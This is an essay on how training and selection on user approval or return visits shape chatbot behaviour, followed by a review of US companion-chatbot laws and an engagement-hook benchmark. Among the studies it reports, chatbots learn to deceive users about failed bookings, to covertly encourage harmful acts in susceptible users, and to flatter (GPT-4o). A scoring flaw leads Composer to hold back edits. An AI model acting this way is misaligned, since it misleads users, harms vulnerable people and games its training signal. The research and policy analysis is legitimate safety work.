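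Here *p*(*y*) is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to the prompt, *s*(*y*) is the answer's score, and η is the step size. *Z* is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model that comments on users' poems praises them 20 per cent of the time and criticises them otherwise. Praise scores 1 and criticism scores 0. With η = 0.5, one update raises the probability of praise to 29 per cent, and ten updates raise it to 97 per cent.

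Real training changes weights that all the model's answers share, so a model that earned high scores for praising poems may start to praise business plans too. Developers therefore limit how far each update can go. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method Meta used for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The method caps the effect of each update and subtracts points when the model moves too far from a reference version.

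### What happens when the user comes back

In ordinary deployment, the company runs no such updates and the model's weights stay fixed, so a user who returns the next evening does not reinforce the model. Its answers may still change what she does. Only the user learns from these exchanges, whereas Skinner's mother and child changed each other.

An assistant can seem to learn from a user. If she laughs at a joke, the next replies may contain more jokes, because her laughter is now part of the text the model uses to generate its replies. This resembles reinforcement as Skinner defined it, since a consequence made the joking more frequent. But she could have got the same effect by asking for jokes before the model had made any, and the effect disappears when she starts a new conversation.

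A stored note such as "likes jokes" makes the effect last. The user can delete the note, unlike her own habits, and the model then answers as it did before. Memory can still make a product more consistently pleasing to one person. OpenAI found that memory made flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

### Four systems compared

| System | Who sets the reward schedule | What adjusts it | How fast |
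|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machine | The maker, who programs the odds | Nothing the player does | Not during play |
| Recommender tuned on engagement | The company, which chooses goals for software that ranks the posts | Clicks, saves, time spent and signs that the user will return | As the user's history grows, though tests of a new goal take weeks |
| Chat model with fixed weights | Nobody deliberately, since it depends on chance, the model's ability and the user's requests | The text of the conversation and any stored notes | Within a conversation, but the weights stay the same until the company replaces the model |
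| Chat product retrained or selected on user behaviour | The company, through the scores and tests it chooses | Ratings, further messages and return visits | Between a few hours and several months |

One product can belong in both of the last two rows. For example, ChatGPT's weights are fixed on any given evening, but what users do that evening may influence the next version.

Users who reinforce a chat model in this way do so collectively. A man who talks to an assistant until three every morning adds a few clicks and messages to those of millions of other people. At most, this makes the next version slightly more likely to talk to everyone the way this one talked to him. He therefore doesn't get a reward schedule of his own, unless training teaches the model to recognise people like him.

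### Why approval does not teach a model to hold back

An assistant that used intermittent reward as a strategy would have to withhold some good answers so that people would use it more later. If developers score each answer separately, this strategy always lowers the model's score. Suppose a good answer scores 1 and a poor one scores 0. A model that withholds good answers half the time averages 0.5 instead of 1, and each training update makes withholding less likely.

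A longer-term score can give a different result, depending on what it counts. Suppose people return to a reliable assistant for 20 sessions and make one request in each. A second assistant gives a good answer only half the time, but its unpredictability brings people back for 30 sessions.

| What the company counts | Reliable assistant | Unpredictable assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of one answer | 1 | 0.5 |
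| Total score over all sessions | 20 | 15 |
| Number of sessions | 20 | 30 |

The unpredictable assistant does better only on the number of sessions. To have the higher total score, it would have to keep people for more than 40 sessions. And if unpredictability drives people to a competitor, as variable rewards drove Hochman and Erev's students to the other button, the reliable assistant does better on every measure. Training on long-term satisfaction would therefore be much less likely to produce this strategy than training on long-term use.

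Some companies do try to optimise for use over time. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, write the ideal goal for Pinterest's recommender as the expected value of

*R*<sub>0</sub> + γ*R*<sub>1</sub> + γ²*R*<sub>2</sub> + …

Each *R* is 1 if the user comes back within a set time after a recommendation and 0 if not, and γ, which is at most 1, can give later returns less weight. The sum does not penalise a disappointing recommendation that brings someone back. But Wang and colleagues found it hard to train on return visits directly, because they are rare, arrive late and are difficult to trace to a particular recommendation. A chat company would face the same difficulty. If a user gets 100 answers in a week and returns the following Monday, the company can learn almost nothing from that return about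 whether Wednesday's poor answer helped bring her back.

Most published training methods for chat models don't look as far ahead as the user's next visit. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) describes most existing methods as handling one turn at a time, and *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) still treats training for longer work with users as an open problem. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (November 2026) proposed scoring an emotional-support reply by simulating how the user would feel several turns later. Such a score could teach a model to say something unwelcome if it improves the conversation later, but it does not account for whether the user returns the next day.

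Training on approval pushes a model towards pleasing the user every time. Flattery is an easy way to do this, because a model can praise a spreadsheet it cannot fix. Accuracy depends on the model's ability, which this training may not improve, so users can get consistent warmth but unreliable help.

Developers also try to reduce that unreliability. For reinforcement learning, Nie and colleagues favoured prompts on which the model's scores were low or varied widely. Their annotators also looked for needless refusals and stock phrases. This evidence suggests that an assistant's uneven quality is mostly a by-product of its limits.

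### Flattery in GPT-4o

Training on approval can make a model noticeably sycophantic, as an April 2025 update to GPT-4o showed in a product that 500 million people used each week. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later because of this sycophancy. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

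OpenAI gave a more specific cause in its longer account a few days later. The update had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

A modest change in weighting can change which answer scores higher. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. The main signal gives honest criticism 0.7 and flattery 0.5, while the score based on clicks gives criticism 0.4 and flattery 0.8.

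| Weight of the clicks | Score for honest criticism | Score for flattery |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 40% | 0.58 | 0.62 |

With the higher weight, every update makes flattery more likely, although neither signal has changed its opinion of either answer.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that changes to memory and the use of fresher data might also have contributed. The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that OpenAI's teams reached a firmer conclusion, that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

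The incident fits the prediction that training on approval leads to constant pleasing. It also shows that constant pleasing can put people off, since many users complained at once. OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That could discourage flattery that people enjoy at first but later regret, if the company measures satisfaction rather than just counting return visits.

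### Choosing versions by return visits

Return visits had already played a part in the April release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI made many candidate versions, kept a handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried these on some of its users. According to four employees, one version, known internally as HH, stood out because people preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to flatter and to prolong conversations, but OpenAI released it anyway.

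This is an exception to the claim that chat models learn only from single answers. No training update rewarded HH for return visits, but the company used them to decide which version to release to the public. In its own account, OpenAI lists usage patterns among the measures in such tests but does not say how much they counted. A spokesperson told the reporters that the company tracks whether users return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

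Krueger, Maharaj and Leike described the risk years earlier in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), which studied systems that could perform better by changing their users instead of serving them better. They called an incentive hidden if acting on it would improve performance but the training method did not lead the system to do so. Training that rewards only immediate results can hide the incentive to change users, because the benefit comes later.

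They tested this with a simple game in which a program repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect. Its score depended on both its current choice and its previous one.

| Present choice | Score if it cooperated last time | Score if it defected last time |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Cooperate | 0 | −1 |

Defecting always gains half a point now and costs a full point in the next round. A program trained only on its present score should therefore defect every time, even though always defecting averages −0.5 points per round and always cooperating averages 0. Programs trained alone did defect. Krueger and colleagues then trained a population of programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Many now cooperated, although each still trained only on its present score. Programs that had cooperated in the previous round tended to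 score better when the copying happened, so they were more likely to be copied.

Withholding a good answer would correspond to cooperating in this game, because the model would lose points now and gain a return visit later. So a company that scored each answer on its own could still, in principle, end up with a model that withholds good answers, if it kept selecting versions by how often people came back.

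In practice, this is much less likely than selecting for flattery. Selection can only favour a version that already exists. A candidate that often gave poor answers would probably fail the intelligence tests before any user tried it, while a flattering one can pass them. Krueger's programs cooperated more often when the population was large and selection was frequent, whereas OpenAI chose among a handful of versions for this release.

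Longer experience with the product could still make this kind of selection more powerful. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users, and that a linked memo set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. Even without calling for unpredictable answers, such a target gives staff a reason to prefer whatever brings people back, whether or not they understand why it works.

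Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, in which programs keep changing places so that none benefits from the effects of its own earlier choices. A chat company could do something similar by moving test users to a different candidate each day. If one version made a user compulsive on Monday, another would get the extra visit on Tuesday. Context swapping worked well in the simple game but not in a simulated news recommender, so a company could not rely on it alone.

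### What rewards for retention have taught so far

Companion apps have optimised for return visits more openly. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment on Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. For each message, the chatbot wrote four possible replies, and a second model picked the one with the highest predicted score. The experiment left the chatbot's weights unchanged.

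Having a second model pick the best of four replies makes good replies more dependable. If half of all replies are good and the second model always picks a good one when there is one, the user gets a good reply 94 per cent of the time (1 − 0.5⁴).

The researchers trained three versions of the second model on users' past behaviour. They gave each version to a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared the results with those of a group whose chatbot had no second model.

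| What the second model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Irvine and colleagues concluded that avoiding bad replies seemed to matter more than finding outstanding ones. When the chatbot avoided replies that people wanted to regenerate, conversations were hardly longer, but more people came back a month later than when it chose replies that kept them talking. Choosing replies likely to earn at least two stars out of four lengthened conversations by 8.7 per cent, while aiming for four stars lengthened them by only 1.2 per cent, which could have been due to chance.

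This is some of the best evidence from a commercial chatbot against the idea that disappointing replies keep people hooked. If they did, the app should have lost users when it made such replies rarer. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of predictability, because picking the best of four replies also raises the average quality of the replies users see. It also measured retention rather than compulsion, and some of the people still using the app on day 30 may have wanted to stop.

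Delaying replies also shortened conversations, by 3 per cent for a one-second delay and by twice that for a two-second delay. Conditioning could explain this, since Thorndike's cats learned best from prompt rewards, but impatience would explain it equally well.

Irvine and colleagues also planned to retrain the chatbot itself using recent conversations. By 2026, Meta had reported doing this on a large scale. Nie and colleagues describe 15 successive versions of Meta's character chatbot. The company released the last eight between August 2024 and April 2025. The main score came from a model that predicted which replies annotators would find more engaging. Other models predicted whether a user would answer within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, and the team used those predictions to choose training examples.

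Each update still scored only the next reply in a conversation. The longer-term signal came from week-long tests in which randomly chosen users got either the new version or the old one. Seven of the eight released versions increased both how regularly and how much people used the chatbots. The largest increases were 8.8 per cent in regularity and 19.4 per cent in amount of use.

Over the project, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6 to 5.8 per cent. The chatbots therefore became more dependable in this respect as engagement rose, though the tests do not show that one caused the other. Version 12 would have been the eighth success, but it was optimised too far for the predicted scores. The scoring model rated its replies above the previous version's 70.7 per cent of the time on users' prompts, yet people used it 2.9 per cent less.

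By comparison, the developers of Pinterest's recommender explicitly wanted people to return over the long term. Since return visits were hard to train on, Wang and colleagues looked for behaviour within a session that predicted them. Saving posts and exploring related ones in depth were good predictors, but skimming many posts often was not. The team also penalised posts that people opened and abandoned almost immediately.

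In a month-long test, this penalty increased the time people spent on Pinterest by 0.35 per cent and reduced how often they hid or reported posts. An earlier version, which used the same one-second cut-off for everyone, had worsened retention among less active users. The improved version therefore increased use by showing people fewer disappointing posts. But engineers chose the penalty themselves, so we cannot tell from this result what software would learn if it were trained directly on return visits.

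### Users who approve of harmful answers

A model can learn harmful behavior without being trained on a long-term score. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chat models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and some approved when it encouraged them. After a few rounds of training, the chatbot regularly encouraged such users, even though the original model had been through safety training.

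The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the users susceptible in this way, while the rest preferred sound advice. Training produced a model that encouraged the susceptible users and gave the others appropriate answers. The model could distinguish the two groups by background details, such as signs that a person was gullible or depended heavily on the therapist. The effect remained when the researchers left out any statement that the susceptible users were gullible.

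This is an important exception to the idea that people who use the same model get much the same treatment. The model had learned to respond differently to different kinds of people. A company that looked at 100 random conversations would find only about two with susceptible users. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also often failed to detect the change.

In another setting, the chatbot tried and failed to book a ticket. Users could not see the failure and gave the chatbot poor ratings when it told them, so training made it more likely to claim success. The user then felt rewarded for a failed task, like a gambler who hears winning sounds after getting back less than they bet. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but more often tried to talk users out of making them.

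None of these models learned to ration good answers. The susceptible users got approval consistently, so dependence through steady reward is the more obvious risk. Most of the training used conversations of only one or two exchanges. Williams and colleagues also tried up to ten, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much. They expected manipulation to become more effective as training methods for longer conversations improved.

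Simulated users may be easier to manipulate than real ones, and the researchers acknowledged that some of their settings were unrealistic. Five months later, the GPT-4o incident made one part of the result more credible, because ratings from real users had apparently helped make a widely used model sycophantic. The incident did not show that the model singled out vulnerable people.

### Products that change while people use them

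Some companies now revise their products so often that a user may use several versions in a day. Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its Composer model on programmers' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a new version as often as every five hours. Programmers' behaviour in the morning can therefore affect the model's weights by the afternoon.

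The signals mostly measure whether the work was useful. In a test, programmers kept 2.28 per cent more of the new version's edits and sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied messages. This kind of training should make good answers more dependable, although frequent changes to the model may make it harder for programmers to learn what it can do.

Composer did at one point learn to hold back. The scoring penalised bad edits but not failing to edit, so during training the model increasingly asked clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Cursor's team noticed that it was editing less and changed the scoring. For a programmer, help would sometimes have failed to arrive, much as on an intermittent schedule. But the model was avoiding a penalty, not trying to bring the programmer back. Flawed scoring of single answers can therefore train a model to withhold help, even if it cannot train the model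 to do so to increase later use.

A product can also change without any update to the model that runs it. *Sports Agent* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an Alibaba product that answers questions about sports. Its factual accuracy fell from 88 to 75 per cent in eight weeks as users' interests, the data and the models behind the product changed. Nobody planned the decline, but for users the reward schedule became leaner.

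The team responded by using records of failures to rewrite the agent's instructions and retrain a separate model that searches the database. The agent's score for factual correctness rose from 75.8 to 86.3 out of 100. The share of users who returned exactly seven days after their first visit was 2.39 times as high in October 2026 as in July. Chen and colleagues caution that the two months fell in different parts of the sporting calendar, so the upgrade may not explain the whole increase. Still, the team was aiming for correct answers, and a larger share of users came back as the agent became more reliable.

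Companies will get feedback less often on agents that work for hours. Jackson and colleagues expect that feedback to be clearer, because a programmer will judge a finished job instead of a single edit. A longer wait for feedback does not by itself encourage a model to withhold good work. If the score depends on whether the finished program runs, making it fail does not raise the model's score. The incentive would change if the score depended on whether the programmer opened the editor again the next day.

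## Laws and tests aimed at unpredictable rewards and engagement

Since 2025, American state legislators have tried to restrict some of the methods chatbot companies can use to bring people back. One California bill described reinforcement schedules, but legislators deleted that passage before the bill became law. Later laws mostly restrict particular features and messages, such as points, flattery or pleas to stay, and usually only for minors. Researchers have also built a test for such messages. Unplanned reward schedules are much harder to restrict or test for.

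### California's clause on unpredictable rewards

State senator Steve Padilla introduced the bill, SB 243, in January 2025. It required companies to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from giving minors rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions". The first half describes a variable-interval schedule, and the second half a variable-ratio or random-ratio one. The same clause also required companies to stop chatbots from encouraging "increased engagement, usage, or response rates". According to the drafts in CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025), a March amendment extended the clause to users of all ages and limited the bill to companion chatbots, which it defined as AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship.

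The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), described the clause as an attempt to address the addictive nature of these conversations. As evidence, the committee quoted a magazine essay, an OpenAI report on GPT-4o, and news stories about teenagers who had harmed or killed themselves. None of these passages concerned the timing of rewards. The essay's explanation was AI's ability to give people what they want whenever they want it, which is closer to continuous reinforcement.

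The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics specifically supported the clause. It argued that "variable reward" mechanisms had long raised engagement in other digital products, often while harming mental health, and could lead to compulsive use. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology, also backed the bill, but in its letter it complained of constant availability and undivided attention rather than unpredictable rewards.

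The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed the clause on free-speech grounds. American courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content, which means the state must show a compelling purpose and use the least restrictive means of achieving it. The foundation doubted that chatbot addiction was serious enough to justify restricting what every user, including adults, could experience. Trade groups such as TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce also opposed the bill, but the letters the committees quoted were about other matters, including the bill's broad definitions, the cost of audits and users' right to sue.

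In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), gave an unsolicited message such as "I miss you" as an example of what the clause would restrict. By the end of August, the Senate had passed the bill, including the clause, by 28 votes to 5, and three Assembly committees had approved it. The Assembly deleted the clause on 4 September.

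### The deletion and the final law

The legislative record does not explain why the rewards clause was deleted. The Assembly's floor analysis, *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (California Legislature, 2025), lists other changes from the same day but not this one. Those changes cut back the reminders that a chatbot is not human, replaced outside audits with self-reporting, and exempted smart speakers and some video-game characters. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, withdrew its support over the amendments and named four that it found especially damaging, but the deletion was not among them.

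Legislators may have dropped the clause because the free-speech objection persuaded them, or as part of a general effort to make the bill easier on companies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's continued presence among the opponents is little evidence of the reason, because the Senate's final analysis still quoted the foundation's attack on the clause a week after it was deleted.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 13 October 2025. The law requires a company to tell users that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it is human. The company must also have a procedure for conversations about suicide and self-harm and, from July 2027, report each year how often it refers people to crisis services. If it knows a user is a minor, it must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break.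 The break reminder is the closest the law comes to limiting heavy use. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, at about the same time. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025), it would have barred companion chatbots for minors if they were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or other dangerous behaviour. Newsom feared that this could amount to a total ban. Padilla returned in 2026 with SB 300, but the January version, analysed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026), focused on sexual content and did not restore the rewards clause.

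### What the clause would have covered

The bill never defined "reward", so its reach depended on how courts would have read the word.

| Feature | Who sets the timing? | Would the clause have covered it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus points for some visits, chosen at random | The company | Yes |
| A badge after every tenth conversation | The company | Only if it counts as encouraging more use, because its timing is predictable |
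| "I miss you" messages at irregular hours | The company's software | Yes, on the Assembly committee's reading |
| Praise in every reply | Nobody directly, since it comes from training | Only if it counts as encouraging more use |
| A good answer after several poor ones | Nobody | Unclear |

The Assembly committee's example, an "I miss you" message, fits the wording better than it fits the psychology of unpredictable rewards. If the message arrives whatever the user has been doing, it is a cue to open the app, like other notifications, and not a reward for any particular action.

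The hardest question is whether a good answer counted as a reward. The clause did not require anyone to have intended the unpredictability, and a user who gets a good answer on her first try one day and her fourth the next does get it after an inconsistent number of actions. If such answers counted as rewards, almost every chatbot the bill covered would have been giving unpredictable rewards. The bill could have covered many chatbots, because the Assembly committee argued that it should include general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT.

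It is also unclear what steps would have been reasonable. A company could switch off sampling so the same prompt always produced the same answer, but users still wouldn't know which requests the model could handle. Or it could generate several answers and show the best one, as Chai did, which would make the product better and its rewards more predictable. But if steady rewards are what make people dependent, obeying the clause could have increased the harm it was meant to prevent.

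A court would probably have avoided these difficulties by interpreting "reward" to mean something a company adds to encourage use, such as points or a timed message. That interpretation is sensible, but it excludes reward schedules that arise by accident.

### Rewards and praise in the 2026 laws

The idea continued to appear outside California. In October 2025, slides from Washington's state technology agency, WaTech (2025), listed "unpredictable rewards" among the addictive features that companion chatbots can have. Oregon passed a law in spring 2026 that mentions such rewards, while the law Washington passed that spring leaves them out.

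By September 2026 twelve states had companion chatbot laws. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that all but New York's and Rhode Island's imposed extra duties towards minors. These generally include taking reasonable measures to prevent chatbots from manipulating users or maximising engagement, for example by offering points or rewards. California's SB 243 has no such provision. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, set out the wording of the Oregon and Washington laws, both of which take effect on 1 January 2027.

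| | Oregon, SB 1546 | Washington, HB 2225 |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted for minors | "a system of variable rewards or affirmations", and guilt or feigned distress when the user wants to leave | A list of techniques, including excessive praise, prompts to return for emotional support, and feigned distress when the user wants to leave |
| Purpose | The rewards serve "to reinforce behavior or maximize engagement" | Required for some techniques, such as praise "designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use" |
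| Effect | None specified for rewards | The techniques cause the chatbot to begin or prolong an emotional relationship |
| Knowledge of age | The company knows or has reason to believe that the user is a minor | The company knows that the user is a minor, or the chatbot is directed to minors |

Oregon's wording comes closest to California's deleted clause, but "system" and "to reinforce behavior" suggest that someone must have arranged the rewards for that purpose. A run of bad answers followed by a good one would hardly qualify. It is also unclear whether "variable" applies to affirmations as well as rewards. If it does, a chatbot that occasionally praises a child could break the law, while one that praises every message would not.

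The word "designed" raises a different problem in Washington, because a company could say that it never designed its assistant's praise to prolong use. OpenAI, for example, did not set out to make GPT-4o flatter people. The flattery came largely from training on users' approval. This defence would be weaker for a company that had noticed the flattery and released the model anyway because test users came back more often. Both states require the company to know, or have some reason to know, that it is dealing with minors, but neither requires proof that it understood the psychology.

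Connecticut's law depends less on purpose. As Tobey and colleagues describe it, a company may not offer a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. This test can cover behaviour that emerges from training, but a legislature would still have to describe an accidental reward schedule clearly enough to add it to the list of harmful interactions.

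The Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) mainly criticizes the bill's vague wording and calls for objective, testable requirements tied to concrete product features. A rule on random bonus points would easily meet that standard, but a rule on "excessive praise" or on how often good answers come would not.

California and New York adopted further laws in the autumn. According to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), Newsom signed legislation in September that requires chatbot developers to assess risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and submit to an independent audit. He also signed a ban on addictive social media features for users under 16. The chatbot law restores a form of the outside audit that was dropped from SB 243. Risk assessment suits unplanned effects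 better than a list of forbidden designs, because a company can look for a harm without first deciding whether anyone intended it. But the assessors would need a way to measure a reward schedule and its effects.

New York's S9051B bars chatbots from using about a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" with anyone under 18. These include flattery, encouragement to keep secrets, and suggestions that the chatbot has emotions or a real relationship with the child. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state's attorney general can sue developers that break it, and penalties can include damages, destruction of data and closure of the chatbot.

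New York's restriction on flattery regulates a reward itself, regardless of when or how often a chatbot gives it. It therefore covers a chatbot that praises every message, which a rule about unpredictability would miss. It is also easier to enforce, because an investigator can find flattery in a single reply. But flattery is hard to define. A chatbot that tells a ten-year-old "well done" after a correct sum is giving useful feedback, while the same words after a careless one might be flattery. Gluck told the Associated Press that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined, leaving it unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends.

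### The argument over borrowed rules

*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, argues that many bills apply ineffective social media policies, such as age checks and content restrictions, to chatbots, which are a very different product. Ambrose accepts that recent child suicides and other violence show a need for regulation, but advises legislators not to spread an "addiction" narrative or make a scapegoat of sycophancy. Ambrose prefers parental controls, narrow safeguards and more research, and warns that nearly 100 state bills could produce a confusing patchwork of rules.

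Ambrose's criticism is persuasive about the rewards clause. The pediatricians defended the clause by pointing to other digital products, but nobody has shown that even a commercial feed follows the schedule in question. The criticism is less persuasive about pleas to stay, because the experiments on goodbyes found that these prolong chatbot users' conversations, though the participants were adults. The Washington State Legislature also took the differences between products into account. The findings in its *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) distinguish companion chatbots from social media and video games, and describe long, personalised conversations that adapt to the user's emotions.

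Ambrose also praises one part of a federal bill, the CHATBOT Act, that would let parents turn off rewards and push notifications. This suggests some common ground, since both sides can treat points and notifications as optional features. These controls would not make the answers themselves predictable, because the next one could still be better than the last.

Supporters of the state laws argue that children are especially vulnerable to emotional dependence and that lawmakers should not wait for a recognised diagnosis. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about chatbot design in *EUDAIMONIA*, noting that companies commonly recall other products after only a few linked deaths. The case for precaution is strongest where a restriction does little harm. Children would lose almost nothing from a ban on random badges, but a ban on flattery could deprive them of useful encouragement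 if companies responded by making their chatbots cold.

### Testing for engagement hooks

Huang and colleagues built a benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing models, that covers some of these concerns. They first wrote a design code with help from psychologists and safety staff at AI companies. One of its rules forbids engagement hooks, meaning tactics that prolong a conversation, encourage return visits or foster emotional dependence beyond what the user asked for. Examples include cliffhangers, unfinished stories and reminders that the chatbot is always available. A guilt-inducing plea to stay would also fit the definition.

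Suppose a user asks a chatbot for names for her cat. It gives her three and adds that it has thought of a fourth, perfect one, if she'd like to hear it. That is a hook, because the chatbot could have included the name in its answer. Asking whether she prefers funny or dignified names would also prolong the conversation, but it might help her choose.

The benchmark uses 969 opening messages drawn from real conversations with ChatGPT. About a third are the users' own words, and AI models rewrote the rest to make violations more likely while keeping the topic and tone. Each model answers every message once. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, judges whether the answer breaks particular rules, making 3,147 checks in all. The violation rate is the share of checks that a model fails. Most of the results date from May 2026, and the researchers later added four models released in September.

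They also tested 16 models on 229 real conversations of two to five turns, in which ChatGPT's first reply broke no rules but a later one did. A model failed a check here if any of its replies broke the rule, so it had more chances to fail.

| Model | Violation rate on opening messages | Violation rate in longer conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 13.8% | 20.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.2% | 24.0% |
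| GPT-5.5 | 27.2% | 33.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.6% | 42.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 33.6% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o | 39.9% | 37.5% |
| Grok 3 | 67.3% | Not tested |

These rates cover all nine rules in the test, including those against flattery and claiming human experiences. On engagement hooks alone, Grok 4.7 again did best, more than 50 percentage points ahead of the worst model. Claude Opus 4.6 used hooks in about 36 per cent of the relevant checks.

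A message counted towards a rule only if ChatGPT or one of three older models had already broken that rule in reply to it. The test therefore concentrates on messages that tend to provoke violations, and figures such as the 36 per cent for hooks don't apply to ordinary replies. The comparison between models is more informative. Grok went from the highest overall rate to the lowest in 19 months, which shows that developers can reduce this behaviour.

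Judging hooks is also harder than judging some other behaviours. Claude Opus 4.6 found them in 49 per cent of the relevant replies, and GPT-5.4 found them in 79 per cent of the same replies. Human raters agreed with Claude 82.5 per cent of the time and with GPT-5.4 57.5 per cent of the time. Slight rewording of the user's message changed Claude's verdict in 14 of 36 comparisons. The overall ranking of models hardly depended on the judge, but a regulator who set a maximum permitted rate would have to specify the judge.

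Hooks were especially common later in conversations. In the longer conversations, they made up 126 of the 273 violations the researchers confirmed in ChatGPT's original replies. A test that stopped after one reply would have missed many of them.

### Why a schedule escapes the test

The design code also has a rule against developers using intermittent rewards to bring people back. Huang and colleagues left this and other rules about long-term use out of the benchmark because a single reply cannot show whether a chatbot breaks them.

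Two storytelling chatbots could each reveal a secret about a favourite character in half of their conversations, one in every second conversation and the other by coin toss. A test that scores conversations separately would give both 50 per cent, although only the first schedule is predictable. Even five consecutive conversations may not distinguish them, because the random chatbot would alternate perfectly one time in sixteen (2 × 0.5⁵). Over twenty conversations, that would happen about once in 500,000 times.

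Twenty visits by the same person would therefore be enough to tell these two products apart, and a company already has records of such visits. An accidental reward schedule is harder to measure because somebody must first decide which answers the user found rewarding. Even a complete record of good and bad answers would not show whether the good ones made her return, or whether she had wanted to stop.

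The result would also differ from user to user. A student who asks an assistant for simple translations may get a good answer 98 per cent of the time, while an engineer who asks about her hardest problems may get one 40 per cent of the time. The same model would give them different reward schedules, so an inspector could not certify a single schedule for the product. To change the engineer's schedule, the company would have to make the model better at her problems or persuade her to ask about easier ones.
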